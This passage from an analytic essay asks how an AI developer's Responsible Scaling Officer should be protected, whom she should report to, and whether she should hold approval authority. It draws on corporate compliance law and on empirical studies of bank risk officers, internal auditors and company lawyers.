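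If the independent directors could veto her dismissal and would approve only one in four of the dismissals the chief executive wants, her chance of losing the job would fall to 10% and the expected cost of objecting to $150,000, so she would speak up.

| Who controls her job and pay | Expected cost of objecting | She objects if the chance of exposure is above | Does she object at 10%? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
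| Chief executive alone | $600,000 | 15% | No |
| Independent directors can veto dismissal | $150,000 | 3.75% | Yes |
| Directors can veto dismissal, but the chief executive would cut her bonus by $300,000 | $450,000 | 11.25% | No |
| Nobody can dismiss her or cut her pay | $0 | 0% | Yes |

The board's power to veto a dismissal does not protect the officer if the chief executive can punish her through her bonus instead. It would also fail if the directors approved more than two-thirds of the dismissals he requested, because she would then go back to keeping quiet.

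An officer whom nobody can dismiss loses nothing by objecting but always risks something by staying silent, so she would have reason to delay a launch over even a trivial flaw. Some personal risk in objecting is therefore useful, provided that any penalty comes from directors who consider whether the objection was reasonable, not from an executive who wanted the launch.

The calculation leaves out honesty and professional pride, which may matter more than money to many officers. It also fits a salaried officer better than a founder such as Jared Kaplan, the last publicly named Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whose shares matter far more to him than his pay.

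### The case for closeness

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look identical, and each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, the subordinate has real authority, because she approves whatever the subordinate recommends rather than guess when at least one project is very bad.

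Applied to an AI developer, the superior is a safety officer with a veto and the subordinate is the team that built the model. Let *E* be the chance that the officer learns which option is best and *e* the chance that the team does. *B* is the value to her of her preferred option, and α is the fraction of that value she can expect when the team gets its way. Before counting the cost of her own effort, her expected benefit is:

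*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If a well-informed team (*e* = 0.9) has aims that overlap moderately with the officer's (α = 0.6), a distant officer who understands the options 20% of the time can expect 63% of the best possible result. She simply approves the team's choice in 72% of cases. If she works closely enough with the team to understand the options 70% of the time, she can expect 86% and simply approves its choice in only 27% of cases, although her formal power is the same.

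Closer supervision has a drawback in this model, since people put less work into a proposal that someone may overrule. If *e* fell to 0.6, the close officer's expected result would drop to 81%, still much better than the distant officer's.

Aghion and Tirole also found that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. Their example is company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, and by then usually have to approve it. An officer who first sees the test results on the Friday before a Monday launch is in a similar position.

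The model assumes that the superior approves proposals she doesn't understand because she gains from them on average. This assumption fits AI launches poorly. A launch that might help someone start an epidemic could have a negative expected value, in which case an officer who doesn't understand the evidence should refuse it. A developer can make refusal the default by holding every launch until the officer has positive evidence of safety. Her veto would then provide some protection even when she knew little, though she would also block some safe models.

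#### What executives tell a strict monitor

Closeness also affects what people are willing to tell the officer. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modelled a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors more, he gets better advice, but they can also monitor him more intensively. Independent directors are tougher monitors, so he may tell them less. A board that is friendly to management can be the better choice because it learns more.

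A safety officer also both advises researchers and judges their models. A research lead might want to ask her early on whether a new training method looks risky. If he expects her to use his doubts against the model later, he may not ask, and she will not hear about them while the method is still easy to change.

The risk that a distant officer will be poorly informed is a serious argument against independence, but it is weaker for safety officers than for boards. Directors meet a few times a year and depend heavily on what executives choose to show them. A safety officer works in the building, and the company can let her read test logs and training records without asking anyone, though she would still miss information that nobody writes down.

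*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) presents a model in which laws that strengthen a board's compliance role do harm in the companies where executives' interests conflict most with shareholders'. Powerful chief executives who nominate their own directors may want more monitoring than shareholders do, so a chief executive's support for oversight doesn't prove that the oversight is good. Chief executives may also entrench themselves by choosing complex projects that they understand better than any replacement would.

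These economists ask what is best for shareholders. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be shareholders, so a friendly board could raise the share price and still be bad for them. The mechanism, that people hide things from those who can hurt them, still applies to AI developers. A developer could respond by having different people do the advising and the judging.

### Compliance for show

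Both sides of this argument assume that the officer's work can change what the company does. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that codes of conduct and compliance programmes may be largely window-dressing. Courts and regulators reduce a company's liability if its programme is "effective", but they have trouble telling whether it is, especially after something has gone wrong. So they look for visible signs, such as a written code or a training course, which any company can copy.

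Krawiec saw two bad results. Companies that profit from breaking the law can buy protection without changing their conduct, and honest companies have to spend money on the same structures in case an employee breaks the law. A firm might choose a useless compliance programme because violations pay better than the expected penalties. Managers might also choose one for their own benefit, if they collect the gains from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses.

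She traced the problem to vague laws. Legislators leave terms such as "effective" undefined, and companies, lawyers and compliance consultants then define them, although these groups have the most at stake in the definitions. AI developers have even more freedom because they also write the original terms.

Krawiec thought most managers were sincere and did not claim that all compliance work is a sham. Her strongest evidence was about compliance structures in general, not officers with protected jobs. A code of conduct is easy to fake, but a company that only wanted to look careful would have good reason not to hire a determined officer whom the chief executive couldn't remove. Job protection is therefore probably a better sign of sincerity than the post itself, although such a company could still appoint someone timid.

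In *Corporate Governance in an Era of Compliance*, Griffith (2016) objected that enforcement agencies impose compliance on companies from outside, rather than leaving it to boards, state corporate law or federal securities law. Prosecutors who demand a new reporting line in a settlement don't have to show that it works. Griffith called for more transparency and a smaller role for government in designing corporate governance.

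If Griffith is right, the many recommendations for board access are weak evidence that it helps, because the authorities making them may be copying one another. His objection doesn't apply directly to the RSO, a post that Anthropic created voluntarily. It would apply if lawmakers extended the rules for compliance officers to AI companies without asking whether those rules had worked. A reporting line may still help even without proof that it does, and the studies that try to measure its effect need to be considered separately.

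### Whom should the officer report to?

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts influential statements of US law, began work on principles for compliance in 2015 and spent years on this question. James Fanto, the drafter responsible for governance, described the debate in *The Governing Authority's Responsibilities in Compliance and Risk Management* (2018).

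Much of the confusion comes from the word "reporting". In the strong sense, an officer reports to the person who directs her work and can hire and fire her. In the weak sense, she reports to anyone she has to keep informed. A chief compliance officer (CCO) can report to the chief executive in the strong sense and to the board in the weak one.

Fanto set out the main candidates for the strong reporting line:

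- **The general counsel** is the company's central legal authority and handles its investigations. Compliance also grew out of legal departments.
- **The chief risk officer** already manages the company's other risks. But a risk officer works within a "risk appetite", the amount of risk the company has decided to accept, and no company can publicly announce how many crimes it is prepared to accept.
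- **The chief executive** can give the officer a seat among senior managers and hear her concerns directly. Compliance officers often prefer this arrangement, partly because it raises the standing of their profession.
- **The board** offers the most independence, but complete control by the board would weaken the chief executive's authority over his own managers.

The drafters took no firm position, to leave companies room to choose. But they recommended that in large organisations the CCO report to a senior executive such as the chief executive, keep the board informed, and meet regularly with the board without executives present.

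Members of the American Law Institute approved the text of its *Principles of the Law, Compliance and Enforcement* (2021). Under the *Principles*, executives appoint and dismiss the CCO, but the board should approve the appointment, the terms of employment and any dismissal. The officer may ask to meet directors without executives present, and should have no other operational duties "if feasible". Any such duties must not create a "disabling conflict of interest".

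This is a sensible compromise between the economic arguments. The officer stays close enough to the chief executive to know what is going on, but the chief executive can't remove her alone. The compromise is not binding, however, and the American Law Institute says that failing to follow a recommendation should not by itself make a company liable. Fanto admits that the drafters "sidestep the cost-benefit issue" of specialised board committees by offering models that companies are free to reject.

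### Four limits of the comparison

An RSO differs from a CCO in ways that could make these arguments a poor guide.

#### The company writes the rules

Because Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy, an RSO could be perfectly secure in her job and still lose every argument.

However, CCOs also enforce rules their companies wrote. The American Law Institute defines compliance to include an organisation's own code of ethics and any standards it adopts for moral reasons or the public good. The institute's announcement of the published volume, *Compliance and Enforcement Principles Now Available* (2025), likewise describes the subject as covering both external and internal norms. The danger that a company will waive its own rules isn't new either, since Enron's directors waived their own code for their chief financial officer.

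This reply is only partly convincing. Most codes of conduct overlap with laws that still apply after the company changes the code, but much of an AI safety policy is not required by law. The responsible scaling officer (RSO) therefore needs some protection for the rules as well as for her job. Anthropic already requires board approval for changes. It could also let the RSO send the directors a written opinion on each amendment, and bar any amendment from applying to a model already in testing.

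#### No prosecutor offers credit

Companies strengthen their CCOs partly because prosecutors may then treat the company more leniently. AI developers lack this incentive to strengthen their RSOs, since no prosecutor reduces a fine because a developer kept a voluntary promise about catastrophic risk. An RSO who wants a private meeting with directors therefore can't warn the chief executive that the Justice Department will ask why the meeting was refused.

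By Krawiec's argument, a company that gets no legal credit for having a safety officer has less reason to appoint one for show, which may be an advantage. But she also thought companies use compliance to look respectable to customers and investors, and AI developers have plenty of reason to do that.

The gap between compliance officers and responsible scaling officers is also closing. California can fine a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, and the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models. These fines punish rule-breaking rather than reward a company for having a good officer, but a responsible scaling officer can still cite them in an argument.

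#### The RSO approves decisions

Most CCOs advise on business decisions, and Griffith notes that compliance does not claim to decide how a company designs or improves its products. But the RSO helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An RSO who approved a release is in an awkward position when a colleague later reports that the tests were faulty, because the report calls the RSO's own decision into question.

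Other industries combine approval authority with independence. US rules for drug manufacturing require a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject finished products, and manufacturers normally keep it separate from production. Such a unit is probably a better model for the RSO than a CCO who only advises.

The arrangement needs someone other than the responsible scaling officer (RSO) to check the RSO's approvals. Fanto cites guidance that internal auditors should not review activities in which they were recently involved. By that standard, an RSO who approves a Risk Report should not investigate a complaint about it.

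#### The judgments are technical and uncertain

A CCO who objects to a bribe can point to a statute, but an RSO may have to argue that a model has perhaps a 3% chance of giving serious help to a terrorist, and that this is too high. The chief executive can reply that the real figure is 0.3%, and the directors may be unable to tell who is right. The chief executive can also dismiss the RSO for bad judgment and sincerely believe that this is the reason.

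A bank's board approves in advance how much risk the bank may take, known as its risk appetite, and the chief risk officer checks whether traders stay within it. An AI company can also openly accept some risk, as a bank does when it lends, so its directors could set limits before there is a model to sell. The debate at launch would then be about whether the model is within those limits, not how much risk is tolerable.

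Bankers have decades of data on loans that went bad, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Anthropic has conceded that one of its thresholds is hard to apply. Directors would probably need an outside expert to consult when the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer disagree. The officer should have to put her reasons in writing so that the expert can examine them.

### Separate risk and audit functions

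Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has made the most developed proposal for dividing these jobs. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*, first circulated in 2022, applies the three lines of defence model to AI developers. A risk team would challenge the researchers, and internal auditors would check both groups.

In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks should have an internal audit team. The team would continually assess the company's risk management, report directly to the board and be independent of senior managers. Schuett argued that it would find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to contact.

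He acknowledged that audits cost money and slow people down, that an audit team without the skill or nerve to criticise its colleagues is useless, and that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he described. His main argument was that developers should adopt ordinary good practice before inventing something new. This is reasonable, but it would not persuade Krawiec, who doubts that the ordinary practice works.

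Experts mostly support the idea. In another 2023 paper, Schuett and colleagues asked people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, including a chief risk officer, a risk committee of the board and an internal audit team. On average, the 51 respondents agreed with each practice. This shows that the proposals are uncontroversial, but not which ones respondents would fund first.

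Newer work focuses more on what the officers would measure. In 2025 Simeon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposed a risk management framework that combines clear lines of responsibility with risk thresholds set in advance. The framework would give the officer firmer evidence to bring to the board. The European code of practice, from the same year, divides the work much as Schuett does.

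Dividing the work this way eases the conflict between closeness and independence. The RSO could work beside the researchers, hear their doubts early and take part in launch decisions. The auditors would keep their distance, and researchers' reluctance to confide in them would matter less because the auditors' job is to read the records. The American Law Institute similarly tolerates other duties for compliance and risk officers where necessary, but says that a chief audit officer should have no other duties.

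Anthropic's stock-market listing may not give it an internal audit team. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Anthropic may well have internal auditors anyway, but auditors who check revenue figures would not notice that a test of a model's knowledge of viruses was too easy.

Finding people who would notice problems is probably the hardest part. A developer could move a biologist from its testing team to its audit team, but for a while she should not review the tests she designed. If only two other people at the company understand those tests, and both still work on the testing team, the auditors will have to hire someone from outside.

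## What statistical studies, experiments and interviews found

Independence could help an officer restrain executives, or it could lead executives to tell the officer less. Researchers have investigated this using company filings, share prices, experiments and interviews, but very few have studied CCOs themselves. Most of the evidence is about people in related jobs: bank risk officers, internal auditors and company lawyers.

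### Studies of compliance officers

According to *Board Compliance* (2018), a draft law article, "very little empirical literature exists" on the role of boards in compliance. For the final version, Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020) drew partly on board committee charters. A charter can show that directors took on the job of overseeing compliance, but not whether they ever met the CCO alone.

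The shortage is largely due to a lack of data. Listed US companies have to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and the CCO is seldom one of them. Few companies publish the CCO's reporting line. Misconduct is even harder to count, because companies don't disclose most of it. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School obtained internal records from three large companies and reported in 2019 that the companies had confirmed far more violations than public enforcement cases suggest.

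People in the profession are more confident than the researchers that reporting lines matter. SCCE, a professional association for compliance officers, introduced a survey of reporting lines by citing the view of the Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit, that an officer's reporting line is "perhaps the single biggest influence on his or her credibility and authority". That may be right, but we can't tell from a count of where officers report.

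*To control or to compromise?*, an accounting paper, is the most direct study of a CCO's standing. It found that companies whose CCOs ranked higher in the management team were more likely to have violated the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. These companies also paid their outside auditors more, even when there was no violation. The paper interprets promoting the CCO as a compromise rather than a control, because it can make it easier for a company to adopt aggressive policies.

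I doubt this is the main explanation. A company that sells pipelines to governments whose officials expect bribes has good reason to hire a senior CCO, and it will probably have more violations than a furniture maker, no matter who holds the post. The audit fees fit this account, since auditors would also charge the pipeline company more.

A capable CCO may also uncover more misconduct. If a company has ten bribery schemes, a weak CCO might find one of them. A stronger successor might cut the number of schemes to six and find three. The company would have less bribery, but its record would look three times worse. In 2020, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found a related pattern in hotline data. Companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An AI developer that records nine breaches of its safety policy in a year is therefore not necessarily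 more careless than one that records none.

Rank is also different from independence, so the bribery result has little bearing on whether directors should control a CCO's job and bonus.

### How careful companies distort the results

Companies that appoint strong officers may differ from other companies in ways that matter more than the officer does. Suppose, in a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are cautious and half are reckless. Each year 5% of the cautious companies and 15% of the reckless ones have a serious scandal, and compliance officers make no difference. Eighty of the cautious companies appoint a strong officer, but only twenty of the reckless ones do. On average, 7% of the companies with a strong officer would have a serious scandal each year, compared with 13% of the others.

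In a typical year, seven of the 100 companies with a strong officer will have a scandal, compared with thirteen of the 100 without one. A researcher who can't tell cautious companies from reckless ones will conclude that a strong officer cuts scandals almost in half.

This is known as selection. It can also make officers look less effective than they are if riskier companies appoint stronger officers, as probably happened in the bribery study. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar companies or by following the same company as its arrangements change. An even better method is to study companies that were required to appoint an officer. Researchers have tried all three approaches with banks.

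### Risk officers at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank every year on six features. Four concerned the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among its five best-paid people, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with a background in finance, and whether it met more often than other banks' committees.

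Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days each year (about 13 days), which was typically 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average bank and one that outscores five-sixths of its peers) had tail risk about 5% lower the following year. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the estimate rose to 13%, which would reduce a typical bad day's loss from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

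Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. The estimated effects on profits and share prices in those years were very large, but Ellul and Yerramilli warned against relying on the size of the estimates.

Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks, but not changes in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might promote the CRO and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the bank would become safer even if the CRO had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's later score from the changes that other banks of similar size made after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. This works only if those changes had no other connection with the bank's later risk, which is hard to be sure of because banks of similar size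 tend to share regulators and lines of business.

Some evidence also suggests that differences between banks persist. Banks whose share prices fell most in 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Either their executives learned little from the experience or they preferred to run that kind of bank.

#### How much was due to the officer?

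The CRO's standing may not explain the result. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's risk committee separately. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a statistically significant link with tail risk. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with higher relative pay for the CRO.

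The pay figures were also rough. The CRO was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations, and for most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the CRO's pay from that of the fifth-highest-paid executive.

Ellul and Yerramilli's (2012) main score also leaves out the reporting line. In an appendix, they tested an alternative score that included whether the CRO reported to the board, and the results were similar. But that score combines seven components, so it can't isolate the effect of the reporting line.

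#### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looked at the reporting line separately. It used 2006 data on the reporting lines of 85 fairly large American banks and measured how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. The shares lost 26% on average.

After adjustment for size, capital and other differences, banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more to investors than banks in neither reporting group, while banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. The gap between the board-reporting and CEO-reporting banks was about $52 on a $100 investment.

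A gap that large is suspicious, and it rests on only thirteen banks. Seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72 banks in the sample were in neither group. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, their average would have been ten points lower. Aebi and colleagues got similar results with a longer period and with profits instead of share prices, but those checks used the same few banks. Aebi and colleagues also had no good way to rule out selection.

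They also found that a risk committee helped only if it met often. In one estimate, having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each yearly meeting added about 5 points, so a bank needed seven meetings a year to do better than a bank with no committee. The average committee met only about four times. Only about twenty banks had a committee, so the figure of seven is unreliable, but it makes sense that a committee that rarely meets does little good.

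Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some estimates. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A chief risk officer who warned such a board might have found that the directors wanted the risk as much as the chief executive did. The same could happen to an AI safety officer, so it matters that a trust with no shares to sell elects most of Anthropic's directors.

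#### When the law forces a bank to appoint one

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let researchers study banks that had not chosen to appoint a CRO. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO, who had to report to both the chief executive and the committee.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared banks that the law required to add risk oversight committees and officers with banks that already had them. For example, if risk fell by 10% in the first group and 8% in the second, they would attribute only the extra 2 percentage points to the new committees and officers. They then compared banks above each size threshold with banks below it.

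Neither comparison showed that a committee or a CRO reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that appointing a CRO increased risk. Banks in general became much less risky after the Act, so someone who looked only at the banks with new CROs would have credited those officers with a fall in risk that was happening anyway.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks on either side of the $50 billion threshold, but these ranged from $20 billion to $80 billion and were not all alike. With 94 banks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Public filings also didn't show whether a CRO was qualified or really reported directly to the committee. The study tested the effect of requiring a bank to have a CRO, not the effect of the CRO's independence.

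Two earlier studies are also discouraging. Hines and Peters (2015) looked at financial companies that voluntarily formed a risk committee between 1994 and 2008, and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks because someone else is now responsible for them. Derivatives can also reduce a bank's risk, so using more of them doesn't necessarily mean taking more risk. But moral licensing would be a concern at an AI developer if researchers stopped raising doubts about a model because they assumed that was the safety officer's job.

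Together, the bank studies are fairly good evidence that appointing a CRO achieves little by itself. The evidence that a powerful or independent CRO makes a bank safer is encouraging but much easier to explain in other ways. A law that only required every AI developer to name a safety officer would resemble Dodd-Frank, and I would not expect it to achieve much.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also point out that Ellul and Yerramilli defined a CRO broadly enough to include a chief compliance officer with bank-wide responsibilities. Some of the officers in the best-known study of CROs may therefore have been CCOs.

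### Internal auditors

Internal auditors, like CCOs, look for problems that executives might prefer to leave alone. Researchers know more about internal auditors than about CCOs because of surveys by the auditors' professional body.

Matthew Ege used some of this confidential data in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015). Companies with better internal audit teams had less misconduct by managers, even after he adjusted for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. But his measure of quality combined the auditors' competence with their independence, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from independence. Executives who intend to cheat might also keep their audit team weak on purpose, which would make its weakness more a sign of the problem than its cause.

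Lawrence Abbott and colleagues measured competence and independence separately in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016). They surveyed the heads of internal audit at 189 of the thousand largest American companies about their teams' skills and about whether the audit committee or management had more control over them. They then looked for unusual adjustments in each company's accounts, which can be a sign that executives are manipulating profits. Internal audit teams substantially improved the accounts only when they were both skilled and independent of management.

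The result is plausible, although the heads of internal audit rated their own teams and unusual adjustments can be innocent. It is a reason to seek both technical expertise and independence rather than choose between them. An AI developer could appoint a retired judge as safety officer and protect her completely from the chief executive, but she might still approve a badly designed test because she could not see its flaws.

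#### An experiment with a surprising result

An experiment can avoid the selection problem, because the researcher decides who reports to whom. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) gave 172 experienced internal auditors a hypothetical company to assess. Some were to report their findings to the audit committee and others to management. The researchers also varied how much evidence of fraud risk the auditors saw.

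The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the audit committee than to management, and they rated the risk lower when they reported to the committee. Most regulators would expect auditors to be franker with the committee.

One likely reason is that a report to the audit committee has bigger consequences. If an auditor tells the finance director that a subsidiary's controls look weak, he may fix them quietly. If she tells the committee, the directors may summon the finance director, order an investigation and ask why nobody told them sooner. The auditor will still have to work with him afterwards, and he may have a say in her next promotion.

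This appears to contradict Aebi and colleagues' finding that banks did better when the CRO reported to the board. But the bank result may be a fluke, since it depends on seven banks. Or the auditors may have behaved differently in a hypothetical case than they would have with a real fraud, when keeping quiet could end their careers. The two studies also measured different things, questionnaire ratings in one and bank share prices in the other.

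The explanation I find most convincing is that a line to the board can backfire when it is the officer's only protection. She can report to more powerful people but is no safer from the executives she embarrasses. The seven CROs may have had boards that also protected their jobs, but the study doesn't record this. If this explanation is right, the Sentencing Guidelines' reward for board access alone is less helpful than it looks.

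A developer could reduce the danger by borrowing two parts of the fund rule, the routine private meeting and the directors' veto over removal.

A survey of certified internal auditors in Australia, which included an experiment, raises a different doubt about board access. The auditors thought that heavy involvement in a company's risk management would affect an auditor's willingness to tell the audit committee that risk procedures had broken down. A strong relationship with the committee did not appear to make a difference. An RSO might be similarly reluctant to tell the directors that a Risk Report she had approved was wrong.

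### Lawyers who must give approval

Most CCOs can only advise, but executives sometimes need a company lawyer's approval before they act. In *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (2011), Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor examined the insider-trading policies of about 260 companies. These policies usually allow executives to trade the company's shares only at certain times, such as the weeks after it announces its profits. Some companies also require the general counsel to approve each trade in advance.

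Trading windows alone did little to stop executives from profiting from inside information, and a substantial minority of trades took place when the window was supposed to be closed. Executives' profits were substantially lower only where the general counsel had to approve the trade.

A general counsel is not very independent, since the chief executive usually hires her and can dismiss her. Even so, requiring her approval seems to have worked better than only setting trading dates. Selection may explain some of the difference, because a company that worries about insider trading is more likely both to require approval and to hire honest executives.

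Approving a share sale is also much easier than approving an AI model. The general counsel knows the law and can usually find out whether the company is about to announce a merger. If she refuses, one executive's sale is delayed by a few weeks. An RSO who refuses to approve a model may delay a year's work by hundreds of colleagues, on evidence that experts dispute. The RSO will therefore face more pressure, but I still count the study as modest support for requiring the RSO's signature.

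#### What equity pay does

In *Executive Lawyers* (2016), Adair Morse, Wei Wang and Serena Wu studied lawyers in senior management. By then, 44% of the corporations in their sample had one. They compared companies that promoted or hired a lawyer into an executive position with companies that didn't, before and after the change. The appointment was associated with a fall of about 50% in compliance breaches and 32% in monitoring failures.

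Those effects are large, but some of the fall probably had other causes. Companies often hire a senior lawyer after a scandal, when they are also replacing other managers and regulators are watching them closely. Whoever it hires, a company that has just had its worst year is likely to have a better one next.

The finding about pay is more useful to an AI developer. The lawyers did less to prevent misconduct when their contracts gave them strong incentives to raise the share price. Such contracts encourage a lawyer to focus on acquisitions and strategy, and perhaps to hesitate over an investigation that would alarm investors. A company that gives its lawyer a place in senior management can therefore lose some of the benefit through the way it pays her. AI developers commonly pay senior staff largely in shares, so the same could happen with a safety officer.

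### What officers and examiners report

Statistics rarely show what happens when an officer objects. Interviews can, although the people interviewed choose what to tell.

Michele DeStefano interviewed about 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large companies for *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014). She examined whether companies should separate compliance from the legal department, as health regulators were demanding, and concluded that separation might not be the best solution. A general counsel often has influence with the chief executive, while a new compliance department may have to build its own. The two departments may also stop sharing information, and other employees may decide that ethics is no longer their responsibility.

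Her work helps correct the picture given by organisation charts, but many of the people she spoke to had a stake in the answer, because a general counsel might lose staff and budget if compliance became separate, and a CCO might gain them. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Chief Compliance Officer* notes that general counsels, executives and compliance officers all name regulatory risk as one of the greatest threats to their business. They disagree about who should be in charge of it.

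Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, disagrees with DeStefano and argues for separation, citing newer evidence that reporting structures affect compliance officers' effectiveness and well-being. Well-being matters because an exhausted officer may leave or stop arguing. But officers who are content with their reporting line may not be the ones who restrain executives most, since an officer could be content because nobody asks her to stop anything.

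In *Legitimating the Legitimate* (2014), Linda Treviño and colleagues studied how ethics and compliance officers win acceptance. The law and public scandals had led companies to create the post, but that didn't persuade other managers to take it seriously. Officers described colleagues who saw them as police or as an expense. The officers had to earn their standing by building relationships and showing managers that their work was useful. Diepenbrock (2017), in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*, cites the scandals at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo as signs that just having such an officer guarantees little.

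The officer needs the goodwill of the people she checks, and she may lose some of it each time she says no. She will probably save her objections for the most serious cases, which is sensible, but after a few years fewer cases may seem serious to her. Interviews are not good at detecting this drift, because she may not notice it herself.

Regulators can also demand documents. In November 2020 the SEC's examiners published an alert about weaknesses they had found at investment advisers. Some CCOs had so many other jobs that they had little time for compliance. Others couldn't see important information, such as reports of unusual trades. Senior managers left some CCOs out of discussions about strategy and transactions, or didn't consult them on matters with obvious compliance implications.

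These firms had all met the SEC's basic requirement to designate a CCO. The alert therefore shows that a company can appoint a CCO and then ignore her, which fits the bank studies. But the examiners did not publish how common each problem was, and they tend to choose firms that already look risky. An RSO could be ignored in the same way without anyone threatening her job, for example if colleagues didn't invite her to the meeting where they decide when to launch a model.

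### The missing evidence on dismissal

None of these studies examines protection from dismissal on its own. Abbott and colleagues came closest by asking heads of internal audit about who controlled their teams, but they combined this with other aspects of independence.

The SEC rule that gives independent directors a veto over removing a mutual fund's CCO is the obvious one to study, but it applied to all registered funds at about the same time, in 2004, so there is no group of similar American funds without it. Comparing funds before and after 2004 wouldn't isolate the rule's effect either, because the industry had just been through a major scandal and managers had many other reasons to follow the rules.

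The evidence about ordinary employees is better. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos reported in 2021 that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when their states increased unemployment benefits. Selection is less of a problem in this study because state legislators don't set benefits according to how honest a particular employer is. The study supports the idea that people speak up more when dismissal would hurt them less. But a factory worker who relies on unemployment benefits is in a very different position from an executive at an AI company, whose main loss might be unvested shares.

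The table shows the most relevant evidence on each feature of the officer's position, including authority and competence.

| Feature | Closest evidence | Result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having an officer at all | Balasubramanyan and colleagues: banks that had to appoint a CRO | No reduction in risk | Small groups; a modest effect could be missed |
| Reporting line | Aebi and colleagues: CROs in the financial crisis | Much better returns when the CRO reported to the board | Seven banks in one group and six in the other |
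| Board access | Norman and colleagues: experiment with auditors | More fear and lower risk ratings when reporting to the audit committee | Hypothetical case |
| Pay and removal | Heese and Pérez-Cavazos: unemployment benefits | More complaints when losing a job costs less | Ordinary workers, not officers |
| Conflicting interests | Morse and colleagues: executive lawyers | Less prevention of misconduct when equity incentives are strong | Companies choose how to pay their lawyers |
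| Authority to approve | Jagolinzer and colleagues: insider trades | Lower trading profits when the general counsel must approve | Careful companies may require approval |
| Competence | Abbott and colleagues: internal audit | Helps only in combination with independence | Auditors rated their own teams |

### When the officer is a founder

Hardly anyone in these studies resembles Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder and most recent publicly named responsible scaling officer. Some of the findings apply to him much better than others.

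The findings about fear apply least to Kaplan. The auditors in the experiment worried about what would happen to them if they reported a high risk, and the workers in the unemployment study needed their wages. Neither concern fits a wealthy co-founder. Kaplan also has the standing that the compliance officers Treviño studied spent years trying to earn, so people at Anthropic are unlikely to leave him out of meetings because they see him as an expense.

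The finding about equity applies more strongly to Kaplan, at least in direction. If share-based pay distracts a lawyer from preventing misconduct, a founder's much larger holding could do the same to him. But the effect found among lawyers shouldn't be scaled up in proportion to his stake, because someone with a few million dollars in shares may badly want a few million more, while a billionaire may not care. A founder also expects to own his shares longer than most executives do, and a catastrophe would destroy their value.

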